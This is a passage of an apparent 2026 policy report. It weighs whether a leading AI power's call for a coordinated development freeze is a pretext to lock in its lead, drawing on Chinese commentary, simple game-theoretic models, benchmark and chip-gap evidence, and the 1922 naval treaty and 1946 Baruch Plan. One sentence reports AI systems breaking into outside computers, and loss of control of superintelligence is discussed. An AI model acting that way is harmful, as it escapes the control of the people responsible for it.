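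Others in the same report focused on Anthropic's business. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect his company from Chinese open models, which developers can download and run cheaply. Liu Shaoshan, who directs a robotics programme in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, said companies gain in the short term from making AI look powerful, mysterious and dangerous. A company that appears to control the future of civilization becomes "strategic infrastructure", and investors value it accordingly. But Liu also said people should take the long-term risks seriously.

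Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, came closest to addressing a lead-preserving freeze. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reports Xin's view that governance should not become a tool for locking in existing technological advantages. Chen opens by saying that winning the race would not protect the winner from the shared risks of AI. This is the first half of the shared-danger argument, but Chen, writing in a state newspaper, draws a different conclusion about who should have to change course.

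The agreement among these commentators is not strong evidence that they are right, since a state newspaper chooses whom to quote. The Fudan analysis of June is longer and gives its sources, and it includes facts that a defender of Anthropic would also want to mention. Its authors make four main points about the company's motives:

- Anthropic filed draft papers for a stock-market listing on 1 June, a week after investors had valued it at $965 billion, and published its call for a coordinated pause three days later.
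- On 9 June it released two new models, although it was asking the world to be able to stop.
- Amodei had not signed the open letter of 2023 that called for a six-month pause.
- Anthropic helps American intelligence agencies. Its two best-known limits on military use, which rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, mainly protect people in the United States.

The timing of the listing can be interpreted in more than one way. A reputation for safety may attract investors, but a real pause would delay the products they were paying for. The new models look less bad given that Anthropic had asked only for a joint pause, a condition the researchers report themselves. Amodei's absence in 2023 is consistent with his later view that the models of that time were too weak to be worth stopping for. The fourth point is the most serious for a foreign government because it concerns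 whose safety the company has in mind, and a better explanation of the dates would not answer it.

### Accepting the danger but asking to help draw the line

Many Chinese voices have accepted that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In February 2025, China launched a network of institutions as its counterpart to Western AI safety institutes. In a paper on that network, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks and the need for international coordination. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes how an influential Chinese account summarized an earlier essay by Amodei in January. The summary was faithful and earnest. It compared the power of AI to a sword of Damocles and called Amodei gentle.

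*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, that spread widely in September. Liu expected AI to match or surpass his own specialist work within a year. He felt he had to join a "cruel arms race" because he thought other companies' models would end his career even if he slowed down. Supporters of a freeze want to end this kind of race, so he might have been receptive to their case. But he wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI, and he compared Anthropic controlling it to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Most of the comments Zhang found online supported him.

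Zhang thinks analysts in Beijing often misread American executives, explaining what they do by balance sheets and opinion polls and missing the sincere convictions behind it. When Zhang told a well-read Chinese acquaintance that Amodei simply believes democracies should lead in a decisive technology, the man found the explanation too simple to believe. If Zhang is right, the popular version of the pretext objection is wrong about Amodei. Carr's version still holds, because he would have expected a sincere belief that one's own side should lead.

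The clearest Chinese demand came on 30 August, two weeks before Amodei's essay, when a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster laid out terms for talks with the United States. Officials often use the account to signal policy. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the post demanded that all parties together draw a clear line between real security threats and "mere technological competition". Before any substantive talks, the United States would also have to prove that its companies were under the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. Otherwise, the post argued, American safety boundaries would become the default rules for everyone. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, summed up Beijing's wish as an equal role in setting standards.

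People who hold this position accept that there is a danger but deny that the leader has the right to define it alone. Scher and colleagues' draft would partly meet their objection, since it would give China a veto on the executive council. Amodei's plan would do much less to meet it, because companies in democracies would settle the standards before anyone asked China to join. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by ABC News, asked what cooperation on safety would look like in practice if the United States wants it while also restricting China's computing power.

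### Other states behind the leader

Governments outside the two leading countries have said much less about a freeze, and their closest statements are about access. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, India's prime minister Narendra Modi said that governance had to include access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent and data are scarcest. In April, African governments and the African Union backed a declaration in Kigali that sought a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa. In July, the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, met in Rio de Janeiro and called for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance. These statements predate the 2026 proposals, so they are only indirect evidence of how these governments would respond. They suggest that these governments would care more about what they could still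 build and use than about who was ahead.

The leader's allies can be suspicious of it too. Canada is an old ally of the United States and has no hope of overtaking it, but its prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that his country had always known the story of a rules-based order was partly false, because the strongest exempted themselves when it suited them. On AI, he wanted countries like Canada to avoid having to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies.

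China hopes to use this discontent. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on Xi's speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls the organization a bet that developing countries do not want to take rules from institutions they did not build. She says China's earlier bodies of this kind have not been very successful, and that she will not believe in this one until more countries join.

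China has also been accused of "pulling up the ladder" on other developing countries. When Xinhua asked about these comments on 9 September, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that China had long been building ladders, according to the transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (2026). A state can be behind the United States and far ahead of Kenya. If being ahead were enough to discredit an appeal to the common good, smaller countries would have to dismiss much of what China offers them too.

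### The same charge inside the United States

Americans make a version of this objection about companies. In September, Karpf replied to Amodei that Amodei's own company was winning the race. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was making a case to stop open models and concentrate enormous power in Anthropic, according to a BBC report that People's Daily Online quotes approvingly. David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, thinks Anthropic uses talk of risk to bring in rules that would suppress cheaper open competitors. Fudan University cites both Sacks and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, who had called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing".

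Altman later endorsed Amodei's September essay. OpenAI has no reason to protect its closest rival's position, so his endorsement counts against the idea that the plan serves Anthropic alone, though the plan could still serve the largest companies together at the expense of newcomers. These companies' interests also do not always match their country's. Cheap open models from a small American company would be bad for Anthropic but might be good for the United States, so "the leader's interest" can mean either the leading company's interest or the leading country's.

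Other Americans make the opposite complaint, that slowing down would help China. US House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the country could not have a moratorium without losing its edge. The two complaints are about different plans, since a slowdown could give away the American lead if the United States acted alone but entrench it if China slowed down too.

### Where the objection is weak

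A claim can be true even if the person making it stands to gain from it. A roofer who warns that a roof is about to fall in will earn money by repairing it, but the warning may still be right, and the owner has to look at the roof to find out. Some people who warn about AI also have little to gain from an American lead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, proposes a treaty under which it expects the United States to lose its technological lead. Xi has no wish to preserve that lead, and he too has warned of losing control of AI.

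The objection also becomes impossible to test when its supporters apply it to everything the leader does. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Global Times two days after Guo's press conference, quoted experts who said that Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused were both trying to contain China. The experts may be right, but if offering restraint and refusing it both count as proof of the same motive, neither is evidence of that motive, and no offer could show that the leader was sincere. The Fudan researchers come close to the same mistake. They report that Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, that the government then labelled it a security risk, and that the company expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue, but they treat this as part of the company's public narrative. The episode may have been good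 publicity, but a reader who counts every sacrifice as publicity cannot use sacrifices to judge whether a company is sincere.

Some of the critics make claims that can be tested. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst whom Qi quotes, predicts that no company will actually slow down and that each wants the others to do so while it keeps going. Anyone can check that against what the companies do. Xiang's complaint about chips can also be tested, because it concerns the terms of a particular offer. It applies to Amodei's plan, which widens the gap, but not to a treaty under which both sides stop and admit inspectors, whereas an objection to the leader's character would apply to both.

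The timing of calls for a slowdown doesn't show whether they are motivated by a shrinking lead or by growing danger. Ma also says that a country whose lead is getting harder to keep will want everyone else to slow down, and Qi cites a Stanford estimate that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk to 2.7%. Calls for a slowdown did become louder as China caught up, but over the same period AI began to do more of the work of building AI, and companies reported more cases of their own systems breaking into outside computers.

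Trailing states have their own interest in discounting the danger, because a government that admits the next generation of AI might be uncontrollable weakens its case for building it. In DigiChina's collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group observes that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while China's models lagged behind, and have taken it more seriously as those models approached the frontier. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. It could also be innocent, since weak models are less dangerous and give a country less reason to worry. Still, a Chinese denial of danger deserves the same suspicion as an American warning. Xi's references to loss of control are somewhat more credible because they do not obviously help China catch up, though they may help it look like a responsible leader abroad.

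Carr's own career is a warning on this point. In the first edition of *The Twenty Years' Crisis*, he described the negotiations that led to the Munich agreement of 1938, which gave Germany part of Czechoslovakia, as the nearest thing in recent years to peaceful change on a major question. He removed the passage after the war. He had seen through the moral language of the satisfied powers but was too ready to believe that Germany, the dissatisfied one, wanted only its due. He also devoted a chapter to the limits of his method, arguing that people who only expose the interests behind others' ideals have no basis for acting or for judging anything right.

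### Why interest still shifts the burden of proof

The objector's best answer is that the leader should have to prove its case, even if it isn't lying. A party should carry that burden when it would gain from a rule, holds most of the evidence for it and asks others to accept a lasting disadvantage. Many institutions already work this way. A drug company has to run trials before it can sell a medicine, and a judge steps aside from a case involving a company whose shares she owns. These rules apply even to honest companies and judges, because their word alone doesn't give other people enough evidence.

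A leader's interest in a freeze can make its proposal much weaker evidence of danger. Suppose a trailing government thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is as great as the leader says, and a 90% chance that the leader would propose a freeze if it were. If the leader had nothing to gain, it might have only a 10% chance of proposing a freeze when the danger was not real. The proposal should then raise the trailing government's estimate from 20% to about 69%. But if a freeze would protect a valuable lead, the leader might propose one 60% of the time even without a real danger, and the proposal should raise the estimate only to about 27%. The leader may be entirely honest in both cases, but in the second it has to support its proposal with more than its own statements.

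Supporters of a freeze can reply that 27% is plenty when the catastrophe might kill everyone. Courts can wait for proof because little happens if they dismiss a weak case, whereas a trailing state that waits for proof about AI may get it too late. If a government counts the catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 and permanent second place as a loss of 5, even a 2% chance that the freeze would prevent the catastrophe is enough to justify it. This is a good reason not to demand certainty, but it would also let a dishonest leader win the argument by describing a larger catastrophe, since the required probability falls as the claimed loss rises. Because of this danger, which is the danger in securitization, the leader must still meet a standard of proof, even if high stakes can lower it.

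The burden of proof also differs among the leader's three claims, which are that the danger is real, that a freeze would reduce it, and that the freeze must preserve the existing gap. Many people with no stake in American supremacy already support the first claim, and some of them support the second. The third gives the most reason to suspect self-interest, because a trailing state could accept everything that Scher, Xi or the signatories of the July statement say about losing control of AI and still ask for a common ceiling that let it catch up.

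## What the leader and the trailing state each give up

A trailing state that accepts a freeze gives up its chance of catching up, which may have been good, poor or close to zero. Suppose again that the leader is at 100 and the trailing state at 80. If the gap would have shrunk from 20 points to 5 over the next three years, a freeze today makes the trailing state give up 15 points of relative position. If the gap would have grown to 40, the freeze keeps it from falling another 20 points behind. The treaty could have the same text in both cases, so nobody can tell from the text which state is making the sacrifice.

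### A simple model of the trailing state's choice

Let p be the chance of catastrophe if both states keep racing, q the chance under a freeze, and L the trailing state's loss in a catastrophe. If the race continues, the trailing state has a chance c of catching up, which would bring it a gain of G. Otherwise the gap widens and it loses W. All gains and losses count from the frozen gap, so a freeze with no catastrophe is worth zero. To a first approximation, the trailing state prefers the freeze when

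(p − q)L > cG − (1 − c)W

The left side is the value of avoiding the danger that the freeze removes. The right side is what the state could expect to gain by continuing to race, if it ignored the danger.

Suppose L is 100, G is 10, W is 20, and the trailing state has a 70% chance of catching up. Its expected gain from racing is 7 and its expected loss is 6, so racing is worth only 1. The state is better off with a freeze that cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 percentage point. It gives up little by accepting a freeze, even though it would probably catch up by racing, because falling behind would hurt it twice as much as catching up would help.

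A more confident state has much more to lose from a freeze. If c is 0.9 and G is 20, racing is worth 16 (18 minus 2), so the freeze must cut the risk by more than 16 points. Even eliminating a 10% risk would not be enough. But if c is 0.3 and G is 10, racing is worth minus 11, and the trailing state should want the freeze even if AI poses no danger. A government that complains of being locked into second place is therefore assuming that it had a good chance of getting out of it.

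These results depend heavily on how bad the catastrophe is. With L at 100, the catastrophe is only five times as bad as falling further behind. If it is fifty times as bad, the 16 points become 1.6.

### What the model leaves out

A state gains from catching up only if it survives the race, so the right side of the inequality should be multiplied by (1 − p). If racing carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, the confident state needs a cut of 12.8 points instead of 16.

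The model also omits civilian benefits. A freeze would deny both states the medicines and economic growth that better AI might have brought, and a poor country may need these more than a rich one. If the trailing state values them at 5, it now needs a 6-point cut in risk instead of a 1-point cut.

Fear of coercion can count both for and against a freeze. In the model, the frozen gap does no harm, but the leader might use its existing AI to force concessions for as long as the freeze lasts. If the trailing state puts that harm at 10, its threshold rises from 1 point to 11. But a leader that pulled further ahead could coerce it more severely, and that possibility makes W larger. If W is 40 instead of 20, the threshold falls from 11 points to 5. A trailing state that fears the leader may therefore have good reason to freeze the gap before it grows.

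Finally, the leader might secretly break the freeze, which would bring back the full danger and leave the trailing state further behind. If the chance of this is 10%, the 1-point threshold rises to about 3.3 points. The trailing state therefore has an interest in strict verification, even though inspections also burden it.

### The same choice for the leader

Now suppose that the leader's stakes are the reverse of the trailing state's, so that it loses G if the trailing state catches up and gains W if the gap widens. It prefers the freeze when (p − q)L is greater than (1 − c)W − cG. With L at 100 and W at 20, the three cases look like this:

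| Chance of catching up (c) | Gain from catching up (G) | Cut in risk the trailing state needs | Cut in risk the leader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | more than 1 point | none |
| 0.9 | 20 | more than 16 points | none |
| 0.3 | 10 | none | more than 11 points |

A leader whose rivals are catching up wants a freeze even if AI is perfectly safe, so its offer is weak evidence that it believes in the danger. This is the sound part of what the analyst Ma Jihua told Qi about leaders who find it harder to stay ahead. But by the same reasoning, a leader that is pulling away would lose by stopping, so it needs some other reason to offer a freeze, and the obvious one is fear of a catastrophe.

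The difference can be large. In the earlier example, a proposal from a leader with a valuable lead to protect raised the trailing government's estimate of the chance that the danger was real from 20% to only 27%. Suppose instead that the leader's lead is growing. Because it would give up so much by stopping, it might propose a freeze only half the time if the danger were real, and 2% of the time if it were not. Its proposal should then raise the estimate from 20% to about 86%. The proposal is evidence of what the leader believes, and the leader could be wrong. The leader could also have other motives, such as fear of an attack by its rival.

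The two governments may also disagree about c, China's chance of catching up. With G still at 10 and W at 20, suppose China puts c at 90% and the United States puts it at 30%. To accept a freeze, China then needs it to cut risk by more than 7 points, and the United States needs a cut of more than 11. Each government believes that it is the one making the sacrifice, and China will see an American offer as self-interested when the Americans think it generous. If both were instead pessimistic about their own prospects, both would want the freeze at once.

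### How close China's public models are

Nobody can observe c directly, but there is plenty of evidence on whether the gap has been closing. The best-known figure, from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March. The comparison uses scores from Arena, where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one (Fortune, 2026). In May 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000.

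The gap between two Arena scores is more informative in points than as a percentage, because adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the percentage without changing any prediction. If the top score is about 1,500, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the best Chinese model would then lose about 56% of comparisons with its American rival, down from about 85% when the gap was 300 points, at least on the kinds of questions that visitors to the site ask.

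Other rankings also showed the gap narrowing through the summer and early autumn. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. The sources may use different scales, so the rise from Stanford's 2.7% in March to Bloomberg's 6% in June does not mean that China fell further behind.

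The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July, and the results show how much the gap depends on the test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that the model came third on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's general index, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. It beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published itself. But it scored 32.2% when British and American government testers examined its ability to carry out cyberattacks, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The testers' report, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), includes a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack.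 A government worried about coercion would care more about the cyberattack results than about which chatbot people prefer.

On an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. The gap in capability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI found that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason in this way. Seven months is worth 3.5 points at the slower rate and about 8 at the faster one, which is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to Epoch AI.

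### Chips, money and unreleased models

The gap in resources is far wider. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion against China's $12.4 billion, or 23 times as much, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). That comparison leaves out state money, which matters more in China. The gap in chips is at least as large. Huawei produces only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, and its share is falling. Anthropic cites a study estimating that tighter restrictions on American chips would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic wants those restrictions, so it has reason to choose striking figures, but it also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of receiving restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

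Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones partly by using their computing power more efficiently. Osmonbekov (2026) writes in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that analysts do not think distillation of American models explains all of the Chinese developers' progress.

Parekh (2026), in *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, describes three sources of American technology that Chinese companies had relied on: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres outside China, and the outputs of American models. In November, Washington and the American companies moved against all three, and the supply began to shrink. Parekh expects the American lead to grow from 3–6 months to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end. These are forecasts, but they suggest that the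 summer's trend may have reversed.

Public rankings also miss models that companies have built but not released. On 22 November OpenAI published figures for the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. During pretraining a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR, a research organization that tests advanced AI, analysed the figures. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that an internal model had moved further ahead of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's best public model.

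There are several reasons for caution about that sevenfold figure:

- The acceleration may be partly a delayed catch-up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and unused computing power at about the same time. A jump of that kind would not continue.
- Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains when publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models improved a great deal in those years.
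- OpenAI used a small set of text for the test, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the method of measurement produced the shape of the curve.

Most importantly, the figures cover one American company. They would show that the United States was widening the gap only if Chinese companies were advancing more slowly, and developers rarely publish this kind of data.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic gives some reason to expect that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the increase. This is the compounding advantage that Anthropic described in May. A Chinese company would have fewer chips for running AI researchers and testing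 their ideas.

### Why benchmarks and computing power point different ways

Benchmarks compare models that companies have already released. Because chips affect what companies can build next, a country can do well in this year's rankings while losing the means to keep up next year. Companies also use chips to run experiments and serve customers, so a large advantage in computing power may not show up as a better score on any particular test.

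Many benchmarks also make leading models look closer than they are. If one model gets 95% of the questions right and another gets 92%, the difference is only 3 points, but the weaker model makes 60% more mistakes. METR's testers have had this problem with frontier models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

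A follower that copies the leader's published methods and learns from its models' answers can stay a few months behind with far fewer chips, but it will struggle to overtake a leader it depends on. If the leader blocks the copying, a chip shortage that hardly mattered before may matter a great deal. Benchmark results may therefore exaggerate China's chance of catching up, while chip figures may understate it because they don't measure how much better China's researchers have become at using the chips they have.

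The evidence suggests that China was catching up in public models until at least the early autumn of 2026, and that the American lead may have begun to grow in November. When Amodei published his plan in September, someone looking at the rankings could reasonably have thought he was speaking for a leader about to lose its lead. An American offer in December to freeze the gap would be harder to explain that way, especially if the United States also offered to stop adding restrictions.

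But the United States has done much to change the trend by restricting both chips and copying. A leader that can lower c by its own actions can make a freeze look like a favour to the trailing state. A landlord who cuts off a tenant's heating and then offers a new lease with heating included makes the offer more attractive but hardly fairer. China could reasonably reply that the freeze should be compared with the position it would have reached without the restrictions. Americans could answer that no country is owed its rival's chips, and that part of China's progress came from smuggling and copying. The model can't settle this dispute because it takes c as given.

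### Why racing may defeat its own purpose

In the model so far, winning the race benefits the winner. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that under the assumptions usually used to justify racing, winning would be extremely dangerous for the winner too. They are arguing against Americans who want a crash programme, like the Manhattan Project, to build superintelligence before China does.

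Katzke and Futerman accept two of their opponents' assumptions for the sake of argument and derive three dangers from them. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, which must include the power to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. The other is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence would do, and care above all about their own survival.

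China might launch a preventive attack on the American project, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons on data centres. The United States could avoid this if China could steal its research and keep pace, but then racing would bring no lasting advantage. Secrecy might prevent both the attack and the theft, but a project of that size would be very hard to hide.

A state could also lose control of a system it had built. A system that could defeat any army could defeat its makers' army too. And the advantage would be decisive only if the system improved too fast for any rival to respond, which would leave its makers very little time to learn to control it.

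The last danger is domestic, because the few people in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over their own country's courts and legislature as over foreign armies. Even if the United States won the race, the people running the project might end the liberal democracy that winning was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that racing is a *trust dilemma*, not a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each side would rather hold back and races only if it expects the other to race, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11% likely to do the same. This is why they think imperfect verification could be enough.

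A rational state might race despite the shared risk. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build. Better verification would change its mind by bringing the 20% below 10%, even if it learned nothing new about how to control AI.

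The 11% figure is less reassuring than it looks because it assumes that a cheated state gets 0 and a state in an open race gets 1. Katzke and Futerman say that a state would consider being at a rival's mercy the worst outcome. If being cheated is worth −100 and the other numbers stay the same, a state needs to be about 93% sure that its rival won't cheat. If the value of an open race is also changed from 1 to −90, because it would probably end in war or loss of control, the figure falls to about 56%. The case for relying on weak verification therefore depends on racing being almost as bad as being cheated.

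If falling behind is as bad as a catastrophe, as Katzke and Futerman assume, W rises to 100 in the earlier model. A trailing state with a 70% chance of catching up should then accept a freeze even if it does nothing to make AI safer, because a 30% chance of falling behind is too great a risk. If the military advantage is smaller or comes gradually, W falls and racing looks better. Katzke and Futerman concede that states could then probably stay roughly level without racing to superintelligence.

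Later work takes up the same line of thought. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) draws on Katzke and Futerman's paper and warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

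A lead-preserving freeze is still unequal. Katzke and Futerman assign both states the same value, 10, for holding back, although they would let the United States keep seeking a general technological advantage as long as it did not build superintelligence. They think a narrow ban is feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI. That is harder to believe now than in 2024, because commercial models now help to build their own successors. If a ban has to cover those models too, it will freeze much of the ordinary competition that China hoped to win. China might still prefer 8 for itself and 12 for the United States to an open race worth 1 to each, but it would have good reason to ask why each state could not get 10.

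## What happened when leading powers offered restraint as common security

In 1921 the United States invited the naval powers to Washington to end a race in battleships. It proposed that Japan keep three for every five that the Americans and the British each kept. Japanese naval officers raised a question much like the one in this report. They asked why Japan should not keep three and a half, and some thought it should keep five.

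Leading powers have made similar offers since, and in the best-known ones they cited nuclear danger. If the shared-danger argument is right and the leaders mainly feared the danger, they would probably have given up things they valued, and the states behind them would probably have joined once they understood the risk. If the pretext objection is right and the leaders mainly wanted to stay ahead, they would probably have given up little, and the states that could catch up would probably have refused.

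### The naval ratios of 1922

The case for limiting battleships at the Washington naval conference was that the race was ruinously expensive and might end in war. Nobody argued that battleships might destroy the world. The treaty therefore shows what a trailing state would accept when the ranking was explicit and no catastrophic risk justified it.

The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, began by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), half of them still under construction. He asked Britain to scrap 19 and Japan 17. In return, the United States and Britain kept a fixed lead over Japan. The final treaty allowed them 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000.

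Japan accepted partly because the treaty also stopped the United States and Britain from fortifying most of their Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines. Naval planners of the time commonly assumed that a fleet lost about a tenth of its fighting strength for every thousand miles it sailed from its base. By that rule, five American battleships arriving from Hawaii, some 3,400 miles away, would have had the strength of about three and a half, much closer to Japan's three. The limit on bases left the American lead in place but made it harder to use against Japan.

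Japan also had poor prospects in an open race. The navy already took roughly a third of the national budget, and the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, did not believe his country could outbuild the United States. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's telegrams, so Hughes knew Japan would settle for six ships to America's ten if he held out.

The agreement lasted fourteen years, but many Japanese officers thought the ratio humiliating, and they gained influence as the government became more militarist. In 1934 Japan asked for a common upper limit for all the major navies. The United States and Britain refused, Japan gave notice of withdrawal that December, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. By then Japan had seized Manchuria and wanted to act freely in China, so resentment of the ratio was not its only reason for leaving. Still, Hurd would expect something like this from a state that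 obeys a rule out of self-interest, without thinking the rule is right.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch, speaking for the United States, told the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose between world peace and world destruction. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he made an early version of the shared-danger argument, saying that there was no adequate defence against atomic bombs and that war would hurt "Victor, vanquished, and neutrals alike".

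Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work in every country, the United States included. It would control uranium from the mine onwards, and nobody else could do research on atomic explosives. In the end no country would have the bomb, so the plan was not a lead-preserving freeze in its final state. The quarrel was over the order of the steps:

1. The states would sign a treaty with penalties for violations, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator.
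2. The authority would begin work. It would survey the world's uranium and thorium, send its staff into every country and take over the dangerous plants.
3. Once this system was in effective operation, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over everything it knew about building them.

Baruch gave no date for the United States to give up its bombs. He said that a country would need "more than words to reassure it" before it gave up a winning weapon. The Soviet Union could have demanded the same reassurance, since he was asking it to give up its own bomb project and the secrecy that hid how badly the war had weakened it. If the plan had collapsed halfway, the United States would still have had its bombs, or at least the knowledge to make more, while the Soviet Union would have had neither and foreigners would have known where its uranium was.

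The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* based on atomic energy (United Nations, 1946). His proposal required every state to renounce atomic weapons and destroy its stocks within three months, while a committee would work out how to check compliance. The United States, the only state with any stocks, would have lost them within months in exchange for other states' promises not to build their own. Gromyko also insisted on keeping the veto.

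The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to bear the risk of betrayal. Suppose that betrayal would mean a loss of 100 and that each side sees a 20% chance that the other will betray it. The side that moves first has an expected loss of 20, and the side that moves second has almost none. If they split the exchange into ten equal steps and checked each one before taking the next, neither would ever have more than 10 at stake, and the expected loss on any one step would be 2. Baruch proposed stages, but the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Some of the steps were also hard to divide, because once inspectors had mapped the Soviet uranium mines, their locations could not be made secret again. In 1948 the Soviet Union offered to bring the ban and the controls into force on the same day, but most other governments thought the inspections it would allow were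 too weak.

Soviet archives partly support both sides of the argument. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov publicly condemned the plan in October 1946 as a device for keeping the American monopoly. That same month, a Soviet scientific adviser privately warned him that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Molotov then suggested adding permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Forty years later, Gromyko wrote that Stalin would never have given up the bomb and well understood that President Truman would not give up his.

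Better terms might therefore have changed nothing. But Stalin's expectation about Truman was reasonable, since the United States kept expanding its arsenal during the talks, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office.

On 30 December 1946, ten members of the Commission voted for a report based on the American proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reprints a newspaper report from that day, which says Gromyko was still demanding an early ban and the majority still wanted the ban and the controls in a single treaty. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Some of the ten had voted without enthusiasm. Time reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had made known their displeasure at American inflexibility, and that only Australia and Brazil still backed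 Baruch's demand for an immediate showdown.

The United States was inflexible partly because it overestimated its lead. Two of the government's senior scientists had estimated that the Soviet Union would need three or four years to build a bomb, but General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, thought 20 years was more likely. If Groves was right, the United States had time to insist on disarming last. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

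### The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963

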